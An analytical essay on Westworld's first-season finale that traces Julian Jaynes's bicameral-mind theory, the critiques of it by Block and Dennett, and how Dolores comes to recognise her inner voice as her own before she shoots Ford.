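# Westworld's "The Bicameral Mind": Dolores's awakening through an inner voice

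## The park, its androids and Julian Jaynes's theory

"The Bicameral Mind" is the last episode of the first season of *Westworld*, a science fiction western that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for HBO, based on Michael Crichton's 1973 film. Joy and Nolan wrote the episode, Nolan directed it, and HBO broadcast it on 4 December 2016 to 2.24 million viewers, the season's largest audience. It received Emmy nominations for writing and directing, and Evan Rachel Wood and Anthony Hopkins both submitted it for their lead acting nominations. The title refers to a theory of the American psychologist Julian Jaynes, who held that humans obeyed hallucinated voices until about three thousand years ago, when they became conscious.

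Westworld is a theme park where guests pay to spend time in a re-created Old West. It is populated by hosts, androids that look and act human and that guests may befriend, sleep with or shoot. Each host lives in a loop, a scripted routine that repeats. The staff wipe its memory between loops, so a host that was killed one day can meet guests the next day without remembering its death. Dolores Abernathy (Wood), the oldest host still working, plays a rancher's daughter. In her loop she wakes in her father's house, rides into town and often comes home to find bandits attacking her family.

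Robert Ford (Hopkins) and Arnold Weber founded the park. Arnold wanted the hosts to become conscious and used Jaynes's theory to attempt it, but he died shortly before the park opened. Ford still runs it when the season begins. He adds the reveries, a software update that lets hosts access traces of their erased memories, and some of them begin to recall earlier lives and deaths. Bernard Lowe, the head programmer, investigates the resulting malfunctions and discovers late in the season that he is a host Ford built in Arnold's likeness. Maeve Millay, the madam of the town's brothel, wakes up during a repair, makes two technicians obey her and plans an escape.

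The season mixes events more than thirty years apart, though a first-time viewer does not know this. William, a reluctant guest who falls in love with Dolores, and the Man in Black, an older guest who kills as he searches the park for something called the maze, are the same man at two ages. Hosts do not age, so Dolores looks the same in both periods. Bernard has Arnold's face, and in some of the private interviews that Bernard seems to hold with her, the interviewer is really Arnold, before the park opened. In the finale she puts these memories in order, works out whose voice has been guiding her, and shoots Ford at his own gala.

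Ford brings up Jaynes's idea by name in the third episode. Burmon pointed out in *The 'Bicameral Mind' Explains What's Next for 'Westworld'* that another character immediately objects that the theory has been debunked. Dahl reported in *The Trippy Theory of Consciousness at the Heart of Westworld* that Google searches for "bicameralism" stayed flat for most of 2016, then spiked in October, just after the premiere.

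### What Jaynes claimed

Jaynes taught psychology at Princeton and published one book, *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, in 1976. Early in his career, he studied animal learning in species from protozoa to cats, because he assumed that a creature that learns must be conscious and that he could use learning to trace consciousness down the evolutionary tree. He came to think the assumption was wrong, which led him to write the book.

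Jaynes began his 1983 lecture *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind* by listing things that consciousness is not. He argued that it is not perception, because white blood cells sense bacteria and devour them, and nobody wants to say that each of us has thousands of conscious beings in every cubic millimetre of blood. He also argued that learning and even judgment don't require consciousness. For judgment, he cited a 1901 experiment in which Karl Marbe, a graduate student at Würzburg, asked his professors to lift two identical-looking weights and say which was heavier. The professors, who had long practice in observing their own minds, were conscious of the problem and of the weights, but found no conscious content for the judgment itself. Jaynes thought we overlook how much happens without consciousness, and compared this to searching a dark room with a flashlight, where everything the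 beam reaches is lit and so the whole room seems bright.

If perceiving, learning and judging can all go on without consciousness, then there could once have been people who spoke, understood one another and solved problems without being conscious at all. Jaynes believed that such people had existed. In his view, they lacked an inner space in which to look at their own thoughts, and he proposed that this space came from metaphor.

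When people were first finding words for mental events, someone might have solved a problem and exclaimed that he "sees" the solution. The word brings associations from the physical world, where whatever we see is somewhere in space. With enough repetition, speakers come to associate a space with the mental event too. They then have what Jaynes called a mind-space, where they can "approach" a problem, take a "viewpoint" on it or push it to the "back" of their minds. A person can move an imagined self, the analog "I", around in this space. To decide between two roads home, for example, I can imagine this self taking each one. Jaynes liked to ask people to remember the last time they went swimming. Most of them see themselves from outside, perhaps from above, though they never had that view.

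Mind-space needs language, so it must have developed after language, leaving a period when people could talk but could not introspect. Jaynes proposed that people in this period had a bicameral, or two-chambered, mind. As Moore (2021) describes the theory in *They Were Noble Automatons Who Knew Not What They Did*, bicameral people got through most of the day on habit. When habit was not enough, one part of the mind reached a decision and passed it to the other as a spoken command. Neither part was conscious. The person took the command for the voice of a god and obeyed. Stress set off the voices, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Jaynes, Julian*, and decisions that habit cannot settle are stressful.

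Jaynes also located the two chambers in the brain's two hemispheres. In most people, speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere, which leaves the question of what the matching areas on the right do. He proposed that the right hemisphere stored commands and sent them across the anterior commissure, a small bundle of fibres between the two sides, and that the left hemisphere heard them and carried them out.

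Jaynes explained such a mind as a means of social control. He thought that around 9000 BC, farming drew people into settlements too large for a chief to supervise in person. Followers who kept hearing the chief's voice in their heads could be kept at work when he was out of sight. They could also hear him after he died, and on this account a god is a dead king whose subjects still hear his orders. Marcel Kuijsten, who directs the Julian Jaynes Society and whom Burmon interviewed, connects this to the ancient habit of feeding the dead and propping them up as though they were alive.

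Jaynes's best-known evidence is the *Iliad*. He noticed that its Greek has no word for will, and that when its heroes have to make a decision, a god usually appears and tells them what to do. Most scholars read the gods as a poetic device, but Jaynes read them as a literal account of what people experienced. He called the men who fought at Troy "noble automatons who knew not what they did", and accepted that this meant nobody in the early civilisations deserves credit or blame for anything. He dated the *Odyssey* at least a century later and saw a change in it. The gods do less, the word *noos*, which he translated as the conscious mind, appears more often, and the hero is an accomplished liar who makes his own plans.

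On this reading, the voices failed between the two poems. Populations outgrew them, and the upheavals of the period produced situations that no stored command could address. Moore particularly emphasizes writing. People could walk away from a law on a tablet and come back to it later, which they could not do with a voice in their heads, so authority moved from the voice to the text. The speaker of a Mesopotamian poem from the time of the breakdown complains, "My god has forsaken me and disappeared". People cast lots and consulted omens to recover the lost instructions, and only gradually began to treat decisions as their own. Jaynes put the change at around 1300 BC in Mesopotamia and some six hundred years later in Greece and Palestine, so "three thousand years ago" is a round figure for a process that took centuries. He believed the Incas were still bicameral when the Spanish arrived.

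### Concept or thing

Whether any of this is credible depends on what "conscious" means, and the word has at least two senses. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, or what it is like to be the creature that has it. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define it without circularity and instead gives examples, such as the taste of food or the feeling of pain. Introspective consciousness is the ability to notice one's own thoughts and recognise them as one's own. A woman uses it when she catches herself rehearsing a quarrel with her boss and knows that she is inventing both sides. A dog with a thorn in its paw presumably has phenomenal consciousness but may have little or no introspective consciousness. Harnad (2008), in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices*, an affectionate memoir of Jaynes, equates being conscious with feeling, and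 so counts all mammals as conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block (1977) reviewed the book for a newspaper soon after it came out. In *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?*, he took Jaynes to mean by consciousness the ability to think, plan, hope and deceive, and found the claim that ancient people lacked it absurd. He argued that even chimpanzees plan, citing one that was given two sticks, each too short to reach a banana. It gave up, then suddenly joined the sticks together and got the banana. Jaynes could reply that he had already classed problem solving among the things that need no consciousness. Block's examples of deceit are harder for him, because Jaynes did tie deceit to consciousness, and the old texts are full of it. Joseph's brothers dip his coat in goat's blood to fool their father, and Patroclus puts on Achilles' armour to frighten the Trojans.

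Block also considered what Jaynes would say about the wooden horse, presumably that Odysseus planned nothing and a voice told him to build it. Block asked whose voice it was if not Odysseus's own, in which case Odysseus did plan, though indirectly. *Westworld*'s writers would put nearly the same question to Dolores forty years later. Block thought the literary evidence had a much simpler explanation, which was that the ancients had minds like ours but a mistaken theory about them. They made their own decisions and believed that gods made them. He concluded that Jaynes had confused how people think with how they believe they think.

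In a later review, Block broadened the criticism, arguing that Jaynes had at most dated the arrival of the *concept* of consciousness. Consciousness surely existed before anybody named it, just as gravity existed before Newton had a concept of it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this missed what was original in the theory. In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, he grants that the book is preposterous on its face but argues that some things cannot exist before their concepts do. There was no baseball or money before people had the concepts of them. Lions kill but do nothing wrong, because right and wrong exist only among creatures that have those concepts. Dennett suggests that consciousness is another such thing. Once our ancestors had the right concepts, which they could acquire and use without being conscious, the concepts reorganised how their minds worked, much as new software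 changes what an old computer can do. The brain need not have changed. Dennett even thought the sensible way to pose the whole problem was to ask how one could ever build a conscious robot, and that the answer would lie in its software.

Dennett defends only part of the theory. He treats its claims as separable and would most like to discard the hallucinations. He calls the two-hemisphere model the "most dispensable" of the claims. He keeps the idea that a revolution in concepts took place some time after language arrived. The makers of *Westworld* therefore took from Jaynes the inner voices that his most distinguished defender rejects.

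Block was not persuaded, and in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* he asks which kind of consciousness is supposed to need its own concept. If it is felt experience, he thinks the claim is plainly false. Culture affects how things look and sound to us, but it also affects feet, which differ between people who go barefoot and people who wear high heels, and nobody thinks feet are a cultural invention. Children learn their culture by seeing and hearing, so the seeing and hearing must come first. He also doubts the claim about introspective consciousness. A small child who says "Carry me, my leg hurts" is already thinking about her own pain, and he finds it very hard to believe that there was a time in history when no child could do that. Dennett replied that Block had assumed the distinction between kinds of consciousness that was in dispute.

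Jaynes's examples nearly always concern introspection, and a reader can accept much of the book as a history of introspection alone. But Block repeats a story from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who once asked Jaynes what it was like to be a person before consciousness. According to Quine, Jaynes answered that it was just like being a table or a chair. If that was his considered view, Block's objection succeeds, because a toothache, unlike a coin, can exist without anyone having the idea of it. The question is more open for introspection. Block allowed in 1977 that people who believed the gods moved them may have been less introspective as a result, and that Freud probably made us more introspective than our grandparents. Such differences are a matter of degree and don't make anyone an automaton, but they are the only part of the theory that anyone has managed to measure.

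### Counting introspection

Diuk, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2012), in *A quantitative philology of introspection*, tested what Dennett had called the "soft" hypothesis, that concern with inner life grew in the writings of the ancient Mediterranean. Homer and the prophets do not use the word "introspection", so the researchers looked for words related to it using latent semantic analysis, which infers how close two words are in meaning from how often they appear in the same documents. They ran the analysis on 37,651 short texts from American schoolbooks, novels and newspapers, about twelve million words in total, to produce a vector with some 300 dimensions for each word. The cosine of the angle between two vectors gives the words' similarity, from −1 to 1. The researchers scored each word in an ancient text one if its similarity to "introspection" was above 0.15 and zero if not, then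 averaged the scores over a moving window of 500 words.

The New Testament scored higher on introspection than the Old, and Augustine's *Confessions*, from around 398 CE, scored higher again (p < 10⁻¹² for each step). In the Greek texts, the score rose steeply up to about 400–300 BCE, and an exponential curve fitted the rise well (R² = 0.92). To check whether these results merely reflected a general drift in vocabulary, the team repeated the analysis with 200 basic words that recur across Indo-European languages. Those words showed no comparable growth, and the rise of introspection in the New Testament was significant compared with them (p < 0.01).

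After the Greek peak, the introspection score fell abruptly, then rose again with the Romans. In twentieth-century books, it dipped around both world wars. In a favourable commentary, *The onset of data-driven mental archeology*, Ribeiro (2014) thinks Jaynes would have predicted this pattern, with introspection rising and falling along with whole societies. That seems generous, because Jaynes described one mentality breaking down and giving way to another, and people did not go back to hearing gods during the world wars. Diuk and colleagues more cautiously conclude that introspection in texts follows the state of society at least as much as the spread of writing, and they call it nonsensical to suppose that people before this period were mere automata.

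Another reason for caution is that the software learned its associations from modern English, so it had to score English translations, and the results reflect the translators' word choices as well as Homer's. The steepest part of the Greek rise also falls some centuries after the date Jaynes gave for the change in Greece. Nor can the finding settle the dispute with Block, because we would also expect the vocabulary for inner life to grow if the ancients had minds like ours and slowly worked out a better theory of them. Ribeiro concedes that nobody can prove that anyone heard the voices.

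Jaynes's theory is not widely accepted, but scholars still discuss it. Kuijsten, an advocate, told Burmon that it has "never been debunked, just ignored", and agreed that it is far from mainstream. Philosophers occasionally return to it. Sleutels (2006), in *Greek Zombies*, re-examined the intuitions behind Block's charge of absurdity. Among classicists, Tegon (2024), in *Exploring Time and Consciousness in Homeric Epics*, calls Jaynes's ideas controversial "yet increasingly validated", a more favorable judgment than most. Moore describes the book as an important but flawed contribution and repeats a long-standing complaint that it relies too heavily on evidence from the Near and Middle East, although one scholar has since applied the theory to ancestral sacrifices in early China.

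Kuijsten cites scans from 1999 that, he says, showed language areas on the non-dominant side of the brain becoming active while people hallucinated, as Jaynes had proposed. But psychiatrists have an explanation of heard voices that doesn't depend on Jaynes's history. *The modular mind and psychiatry* describes the psychologist Christopher Frith's model, in which a person produces a thought, fails to register having produced it, and so hears it as somebody else's. The suggested communication between the hemispheres runs in the opposite direction from Jaynes's, with the left side producing the speech and the right side failing to recognise it as its own. Arnold left Dolores in roughly this condition, unable to recognise her inner voice as hers.

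## How Dolores comes to recognise the voice as her own

The hosts hear voices because Arnold programmed them to. In the third episode, Bernard reports that malfunctioning hosts have been talking to somebody called Arnold, and Ford explains who Arnold was. IMDb quotes much of the conversation. After a year of work, the hosts began to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation. Arnold cared little for "the appearance of intellect or wit" and turned to Jaynes's theory for something more. When Bernard says he thought the theory was debunked, Ford grants that it may have been as an account of the human mind, "but not as a blueprint for building an artificial one".

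Arnold had the hosts hear their programming as an inner monologue, "with hopes that, in time, their own voice would take over", as Ford says in a line quoted by Dahl. Marcel Kuijsten points out in *Westworld and the Bicameral Mind*, the Julian Jaynes Society's episode-by-episode commentary on the season, that the voice gave the hosts commands, and that Arnold hoped it would also "bootstrap consciousness" by starting a dialogue of their own. In the park, the voice's only remaining use is control, and staff still direct hosts with spoken commands.

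Ford's distinction is fair. The story works even if Jaynes was wrong about Homer and the Bronze Age, because his theory could still describe a mind that an engineer might try to build.

### From the pyramid to the maze

Arnold first imagined consciousness as a pyramid whose steps were memory, improvisation and self-interest. When Bernard asks what was at the top, Ford answers that they never got there. Kuijsten objects that all animals have something we might call self-interest. Improvisation is also common among hosts, who can adapt their storylines to suit each guest, as Cascales and Fernández-Urtasun (2019) note in *Redefiniendo la identidad*. But the hosts plainly lacked memory, because the staff kept erasing it.

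The finale shows why Arnold gave up the pyramid. In a flashback to before the park opened, Dolores tells him she knows where his maze ends and leads him to a churchyard, where a toy maze lies buried at a grave with her name on it. He explains that he gave her a voice to guide her up the pyramid, but she never reached the top. He then realised that consciousness is a journey inward and not upward. In the dialogue recorded in Logos con carne's *Westworld* (2018), a blogger's scene-by-scene notes, he tells her that every choice could bring her "closer to the center" or send her spiralling out to the edges and to madness.

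A designer can build a pyramid one step at a time, but a host has to find its own way through a maze and can take wrong turns. The maze suits the pyramid's missing top step because Arnold couldn't install that step as he could a memory. If he had told Dolores whose voice she was hearing, she would have had one more line of programming to repeat. So he asks her whose voice he has been wanting her to hear, and she answers that she is trying but doesn't understand. Hosts also risk madness, as Bernard indicates later in the episode when he tells Maeve that a handful have woken over the years and that most went insane.

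The toy had belonged to Arnold's dead son, Charlie. According to The Mary Sue's *Westworld's Season 1 Finale, "The Bicameral Mind"*, the Man in Black, who has hunted the maze all season believing it would let hosts fight back, receives a child's puzzle and asks Ford, "What is this bullshit?" Digital Trends also found the explanation "remarkably mundane".

Arnold treats Dolores's answer in the churchyard as close enough. He tells her she is alive and that they cannot open the park. Ford didn't believe him, and Logos con carne suggests Ford may have been right, since Dolores has just failed to understand the one thing the maze was for. Yet Ford tells her in the finale that she eventually solved the maze. His remark is easier to reconcile with the churchyard scene if solving the maze meant passing what he calls "a test of empathy, imagination", which is a lesser achievement than recognising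 the voice.

### Memory, repetition, error and suffering

For most of the season the reveries appear to be Ford's invention. In the finale he tells Dolores that Arnold wrote the update first, for her, and that it was the key to the maze. Favard, in *The maze wasn't made for you*, compares the hosts' erased memories with a plot in Jonathan Nolan's earlier series *Person of Interest*. In that plot, a programmer builds a superintelligent computer and makes it delete itself every midnight so that it cannot become a person. The computer secretly sets up a company whose employees copy its memories onto paper and type them back in the next day. The hosts have no such way to recover their memories until the reveries, and the memories that then return are largely painful, including decades of assaults on Dolores.

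Memory matters because the hosts repeat themselves. In the seventh episode, the Julian Jaynes Society quotes Bernard as telling Theresa Cullen, a park executive, that "out of repetition comes variation", and that after countless cycles the hosts were on the verge of some kind of change. In the first episode, Ford similarly says that evolution produced all sentient life with a single tool, the mistake. A loop gives a host thousands of chances to depart from its script by accident, but these departures can build on one another only if traces of them survive the staff's memory wipes.

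Evolution also needs something to favour one mistake over another, and in the show suffering comes closest to doing this. In the finale, Ford tells Bernard that suffering was Arnold's key insight and what led the hosts to wake. Cascales and Fernández-Urtasun quote Ford's definition of suffering, which in English is "the pain that the world is not as you want it to be". The Showbiz Junkies recap reports the same claim. A host that remembers its pain has a reason to want its day to go differently. Ford adds that the hosts needed time to understand their enemy, so the years of abuse also taught them what people are like.

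The fourth episode links suffering to consciousness more gently. Dolores is grieving for her parents, and her interviewer offers to take the feeling away. She refuses because the pain is all she has left of them. Bernard says almost the same about his dead son in the previous episode. Dolores had expected grief to make her smaller inside, but she tells the interviewer that she feels "spaces opening up" in her, like a building with rooms she has never explored, a line the Julian Jaynes Society also quotes. Cascales and Fernández-Urtasun think it is no accident that her name is the Spanish word for pains. Similarly, when Maeve asks Bernard to delete her memories of her daughter, he says he can't do it without destroying her consciousness.

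Suffering cannot be the whole cause of Dolores's awakening. She spent over thirty years in the same loop, and her suffering did not wake her during the years when she could not remember it. Arnold pronounced her alive before the first guest had arrived. In the churchyard he speaks of choices, while Ford speaks of pain after Arnold's death has made him suffer too.

It is also unclear how much of the pain Arnold designed. Each host has a "cornerstone", an invented piece of its past on which the rest of its personality depends. Cascales and Fernández-Urtasun describe it as a false traumatic memory, but Favard finds only two hosts, Bernard and the outlaw Armistice, whose original backstories seem traumatic. Favard attributes most of the hosts' trauma to what happened to them in the park.

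### The voice from the second episode to the last

In the second episode, a voice tells Dolores to wake up and then asks, "do you remember?", according to the Julian Jaynes Society. In the third, the same question brings back a memory of the Man in Black in her family's barn. Later in that episode, she points a gun at an attacker in the barn but cannot fire. She remembers the Man in Black again, the voice urges her to "kill him", and she shoots. Doux Reviews (2016) notes that her attacker is a host, so she has not wounded a human, but that she has overridden the programming that kept her from using a gun. She has remembered, departed from her script and protected herself, which are the pyramid's three lower steps, but she believes she is following somebody else's order.

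After that, the voice mostly tells her to search. In the fifth episode, she is in a graveyard with William and his companion Logan when she has a vision and hears "find me". She replies, "show me how". The Julian Jaynes Society wonders whether Arnold is prompting her here. In the eighth episode, she has another vision by a river and hears "Come find me". In the ninth, she goes down a flight of stairs and meets Arnold himself, in what Kuijsten calls a hallucinatory encounter, and hears "Remember". The instruction to "find me" was fairly literal, since the maze ends at her own grave.

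The last conversation takes place in Arnold's old field lab, where Ford repairs Dolores after her death scene on the beach. He shows her a picture of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* and points out that the figure of God sits inside a shape like a human brain. He interprets this to mean that the divine gift comes "from our own minds". He asks whether she understands who she needs to become. She cries and does not answer, and he leaves.

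She then sits in one of two facing chairs, as she did in her interviews with Arnold, and sees him in the other. He asks whether she knows where she is. She says she is in a dream and repeats the speech that opened the episode. He asks whose voice she has been hearing all this time, and his voice turns into hers as he speaks. A second Dolores now sits in his chair, wearing the blue dress of her rancher's-daughter role. After the first Dolores says she wants to confront, "after this long and vivid nightmare, myself", and who she must become, the other chair is empty.

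The Mary Sue and Kuijsten both describe the voice Dolores hears changing from Arnold's to her own. Logos con carne describes an extra step, in which Arnold's voice changes into Ford's before it becomes hers.

### Three candidates for the speaker

Arnold is the obvious candidate for the voice's source. He designed it, the speaker has his face when Dolores sees him, and she is not the only one to hear him. Teddy, the gunslinger who loves her, hears Arnold say "Remember!" in the finale, and the host who first alarmed the programmers also called the voice he heard Arnold. Ploughshares' *In HBO's Westworld, Literature Is the Key to Personhood* describes Dolores as hearing Arnold's voice inside her head. But Arnold has been dead for over thirty years, and Ford denies Bernard's suggestion that he is still at work in the park. If Arnold is speaking, it is through code he left behind, which would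 have to handle situations he never saw.

Ford is alive and has the means to be the source of the voice. He released the reveries to the other hosts, and a technician finds that somebody using Arnold's name has altered Maeve far beyond what her two helpers did, so a living person can work in the park under a dead man's name. In the field lab, Ford nearly tells Dolores the answer minutes before she reaches it, and her last words to herself, about who she must become, echo his question. If Logos con carne heard the scene correctly, his voice is even part of the change. The scenes with William are evidence against Ford as the source, however, because they happen more than thirty years before the gala. By his own account, he did not believe then that she was conscious, and he had no evident reason to coax her toward consciousness. But the timelines are mixed, so she may be adding the voice as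 she remembers those days.

In the scene, the voice turns out to be Dolores's own. Tricycle's *The Dharma of Westworld* accepts this, and says she had mistaken it for Arnold's, which for her was in effect the voice of God. This explains why the voice so often points to things in her past. It also means that in the barn she gave herself the order to shoot. Block made the same point about Odysseus and the wooden horse.

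These answers conflict only if we assume the voice had the same owner throughout. In the third episode, Ford describes a handover in which code that Arnold wrote runs as a monologue until the host's own voice replaces it. Similarly, a child who tells herself to look both ways is using her mother's words, but she is still the one thinking them. The show never establishes when the handover happened. Dolores may have been talking to herself since the barn and only noticed in the lab, or the voice may have become hers when she claimed it as her own.

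Doug Wise interprets the voice using the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea of the call of conscience. Heidegger thought that we mostly live as others do, absorbed in roles we never chose, and that conscience calls us back to ourselves. The call seems to come from outside because we neither plan it nor want it, but it comes from ourselves. Other people literally wrote Dolores's role for her, and "find me" would fit Heidegger's description well, but "kill him" would not, because he thought the call of conscience gives no instructions. In this respect the barn scene, where Dolores hears "kill him", is closer to Jaynes's theory, in which the inner voice gives commands.

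### How the recipe differs from Jaynes

In Jaynes's account, nobody designed the voices. He compared some of the societies governed by them to insect nests, with hallucinated directions in place of the queen's chemical signals. Arnold, however, wrote his voice into the hosts deliberately and wanted them to outgrow it. The park most resembles a bicameral kingdom in its ordinary business, where staff speak and hosts obey. In the eighth episode, Maeve studies her own design and says it is "like two minds arguing with each other", which Kuijsten thinks may be a reference to the theory. If so, it is a loose one, because one of Jaynes's two chambers commanded and the other obeyed without argument.

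In the barn scene, the voice has the same trigger as in Jaynes's theory, the stress of a hard decision. Dolores cannot shoot and cannot safely do nothing, until a command breaks the deadlock. Kuijsten calls the scene a nice representation of what such moments must have been like for bicameral people. But "Remember" and "find me" often come when she has nothing pressing to decide, and they create a problem for her, whereas Jaynes's voices solved one.

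The show differs most from Jaynes over what ends the voices. Cascales and Fernández-Urtasun write that, according to Jaynes, a traumatic experience is necessary to break the bicameral mind, but that is the show's theory more than his. Jaynes blamed overpopulation, writing, and the migrations that followed disasters such as the eruption of Thera, a volcano in the Aegean. Those disasters made people suffer, but they mattered to his theory because they destroyed the stable order on which the voices depended. In his Mesopotamian poem, the man grieves after his god has left him. Jaynes did suggest that invasions favoured people who could smile at a conqueror while hating him inwardly, but their advantage was the ability to deceive, and the pain was only the occasion for it.

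The voices also end differently. In Jaynes's account, people stopped hearing their gods and took centuries to learn another way of deciding, whereas Dolores keeps hearing her voice until she recognises it, and then the change is over in a moment. The SF Encyclopedia's summary of Jaynes is closer to the show, with people beginning to recognise the voices as their own thoughts in the chaotic centuries after about 1000 BCE.

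The series and Jaynes's theory agree most closely on what replaces the voice. Kuijsten reads the centre of the maze as the host's own mind-space, in which Arnold's hallucinated guidance has become an inner dialogue and an analog "I" can tell its own story. The season supports this reading well. Dolores's image of unexplored rooms is the kind of spatial metaphor from which Jaynes thought mind-space was built. In the third episode, her interviewer gives her *Alice in Wonderland* to read, which Kuijsten takes as a possible nudge toward consciousness. By the finale, however, Ford credits the reveries and suffering, and the books are no longer part of the explanation.

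Kuijsten's reading also explains Dolores's trouble with time. Jaynes held that consciousness constantly fits events into a story with a before and an after, and that we can be conscious of time only by picturing it as a kind of space. For most of the season Dolores has vivid memories but can't place them in time, so events from thirty years ago seem to be happening now. She doesn't realise that William and the Man in Black are the same man until the Man in Black tells her what became of William.

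The second Dolores in the chair also fits the theory, if we correctly identify which one is the analog "I". Jaynes said the analog "I" has no content of its own and does the looking, as in his swimming example, while the self develops later and is something the analog "I" looks at. On that account, the Dolores in the blue dress is the self, and the Dolores looking across at her is the analog "I". Jaynes also said bicameral people had to obey their voices because they had no mind-space in which to question them or rebel. Dolores now has that mind-space, and when the other chair is empty, she looks over at the dress and the gun that Ford has left for her.

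## Ford's staged revolt and whether Dolores chose it

The gun is the one Dolores used to kill Arnold before the park opened. Gizmodo Australia's recap of the finale points out that Ford admits he had already left it for her to find earlier in the season. Once she had it, she began to relive, alone, the journey she had made with William some thirty years before. The gala where she shoots Ford with it is the last step of a plan that includes most of what viewers have seen since the first episode.

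### Ford's last story

Ford started with the reveries. He then dug up Escalante, the buried town where Arnold died, and brought back Wyatt, a villain he and Arnold had been developing before the park opened. Gizmodo Australia also credits him with using Arnold's codes to push Maeve and Bernard towards freedom. In the field lab, according to Showbiz Junkies, he tells Dolores that his dreams have taken thirty-five years, the time he thought the hosts needed.

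Ford's employers give him the occasion for the revolt. Charlotte Hale, the executive director of Delos, which owns the park, wants a simpler Westworld and gets the board to vote him out. He announces his retirement at a party for his final narrative, "Journey into Night", so the people who control the park are all in one place when the narrative begins.

The park keeps its retired hosts in cold storage. During the party, Lee Sizemore, the head of narrative, finds the storage floor empty. Doux Reviews guesses that Maeve freed the hosts as part of Ford's design, since her escape takes her through that floor. Lisa Joy confirmed in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* that these are the hosts who walk out of the woods at the gala. She added that these hosts are not "as immediately present as Dolores", because the staff put a drill up a host's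 nose when they retire it.

Before the gala, Ford gives the board a preview on the beach. The Man in Black has stabbed Dolores, and Teddy carries her to the sea. She tells him there is nowhere to run. They have lived their whole lives in this place without seeing that it has an order meant to keep them there. "The beautiful trap is inside of us," she says. She dies in his arms, and Teddy says this may be the beginning of a new chapter. Then floodlights come on, the two hosts freeze, and the camera pulls back to show the board members sitting in rows on the sand. Hale hates the story and tells Sizemore he can rewrite it once Ford is gone.

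Everything Dolores says on the beach is true, but she says it because Ford wrote it. The speech is part of a play he staged, so it doesn't prove that she is waking up. It also casts doubt on the later scene in the field lab, where her words to herself about who she must become sound just as scripted.

At the gala, Ford tells the guests he had hoped his stories would help people become better, but he got "a prison of our own sins" instead. He says people cannot or will not change, but he has found someone who can. His new story begins with the birth of a new people, a villain named Wyatt and a killing, "This time by choice" (as quoted on IMDb). Dolores tells Teddy that the world belongs to the hosts. She walks up behind Ford and shoots him, then shoots guests while the retired hosts open fire from the trees. The Man in Black, who has wanted hosts that could fight back, laughs when a bullet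 hits him.

### Two killings

"This time" refers to Arnold, who had failed to persuade Ford not to open the park. Destroying the hosts would not have been enough, because the staff could rebuild them. Arnold merged Dolores's programming with Wyatt's, and she and Teddy shot the other hosts. Then he put his son's favourite song on a gramophone and sat down in the street. He told Dolores that the stakes had to be "real, irreversible", and that he was the one person nobody could bring back. She shot him in the back of the head, then shot Teddy, then herself. The plan almost worked, but Ford opened the park anyway, and William's money later rescued it.

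TheWrap's *Untangling the Many Complex Plot Threads in the 'Westworld' Season Finale* identifies a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, "These violent delights have violent ends", as what set Dolores off, while Gizmodo Australia suggests it was the music. On either account, Arnold used her as a weapon. Ford confirms this in the lab when he tells her that Arnold made her pull the trigger.

Nobody orders Dolores to shoot Ford at the gala. Refinery29 (2016) describes the two scenes as parallel, except that this time she makes the choice. Mic's *The ‘Westworld’ finale revealed Ford's new narrative, teasing a chaotic season 2* reports that Ford orders her to shoot him, but that seems to be a mistake. The closest he comes is in the field lab, where he shows her the gun, asks her about who she needs to become, and then asks her to forgive him.

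The music is better evidence that Dolores did not choose to kill Ford. Arnold's gramophone was playing Debussy's "Rêverie", and the same piece plays as Dolores walks up to Ford. Marshall, in *Music as a Source of Narrative Information in Hbo’s Westworld*, traces it through the season. In the eighth episode, Maeve is hysterical and no longer responds to voice commands, so Ford plays her the "Rêverie" and she calms down at once. He describes it as a failsafe in every host's programming. Marshall concludes that the hosts are not wholly in control of themselves, and that the deaths of Arnold and Ford are closer to assisted suicide than to murder.

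"Assisted suicide" seems right for both Arnold and Ford, since each wanted to die and arranged for Dolores to kill him. The inference that the music controls Dolores is weaker. When Ford uses the piece on Maeve, it calms her, whereas Dolores turns violent at the gala. The piece also plays there while Teddy is remembering the massacre at Escalante, so it may be part of his memory and have no effect on Dolores.

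### Foreseeing and dictating

Even without the music, one can argue that Dolores is still following a script. Gizmodo Australia calls Ford's whole plan "another set of loops". Ford has rebuilt the conditions of Arnold's death, with the same town, the same gun and the same villain, and the same host again shoots her maker. On this reading, Dolores recognises her own voice in the lab but also merges fully with Wyatt, so the person who walks up to Ford is partly a killer whom Arnold programmed into her. That programming is a less obvious manipulation than the gramophone.

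In the week after the broadcast, TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* asked the show's executive producers whether Dolores was just doing what her programmer wanted, as she always had, if Ford's story required her to kill him in front of the board. Nolan answered that the season ends on the difference between "having your actions dictated and having them understood". He had studied programming in college and liked that a simple program either works or doesn't. Larger programs are harder to predict, although someone who went through the code piece by piece should still be able to work out what it will do. Nolan thought Dolores chose to kill Ford and that Ford, who made her, could foresee the choice. Doux Reviews had already made the same argument in theological terms, saying that the killing was part of Ford's design but not of her programming, because God can know what will happen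 without causing it.

Nolan is right that predicting a choice doesn't by itself make it any less a choice. A woman married for thirty years may know that her husband will turn down a promotion, but the decision is still his. Ford's beach scene needed a dying Dolores, and the Man in Black, a human whom nobody programmed, stabbed her. If Ford was counting on that, he predicted a man's behaviour as successfully as a host's, and we don't excuse the Man in Black because of it.

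But Ford did much more than predict. Suppose the wife wanted her husband to refuse the promotion, so she arranged for him to have cruel bosses for thirty years, wiped his memory of them every night, and restored all the memories in the week of the offer. We would hesitate to call the refusal his own. Ford controlled what Dolores remembered and when. He kept her in a loop where guests assaulted her, and he believed her suffering would wake her. Gizmodo Australia compares this belief to the way privileged people glorify other people's pain. Ford then supplied the weapon and the audience, and stood with his back to her.

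Nolan's analogy makes the difficulty worse, because a programmer who can read the code can usually rewrite it too. If Ford had looked ahead and seen Dolores putting the gun down, he could have altered her and looked again. Someone who can keep adjusting a mind until it does what he wants doesn't need to give it orders, so it matters little whether we call the result a forecast or an instruction.

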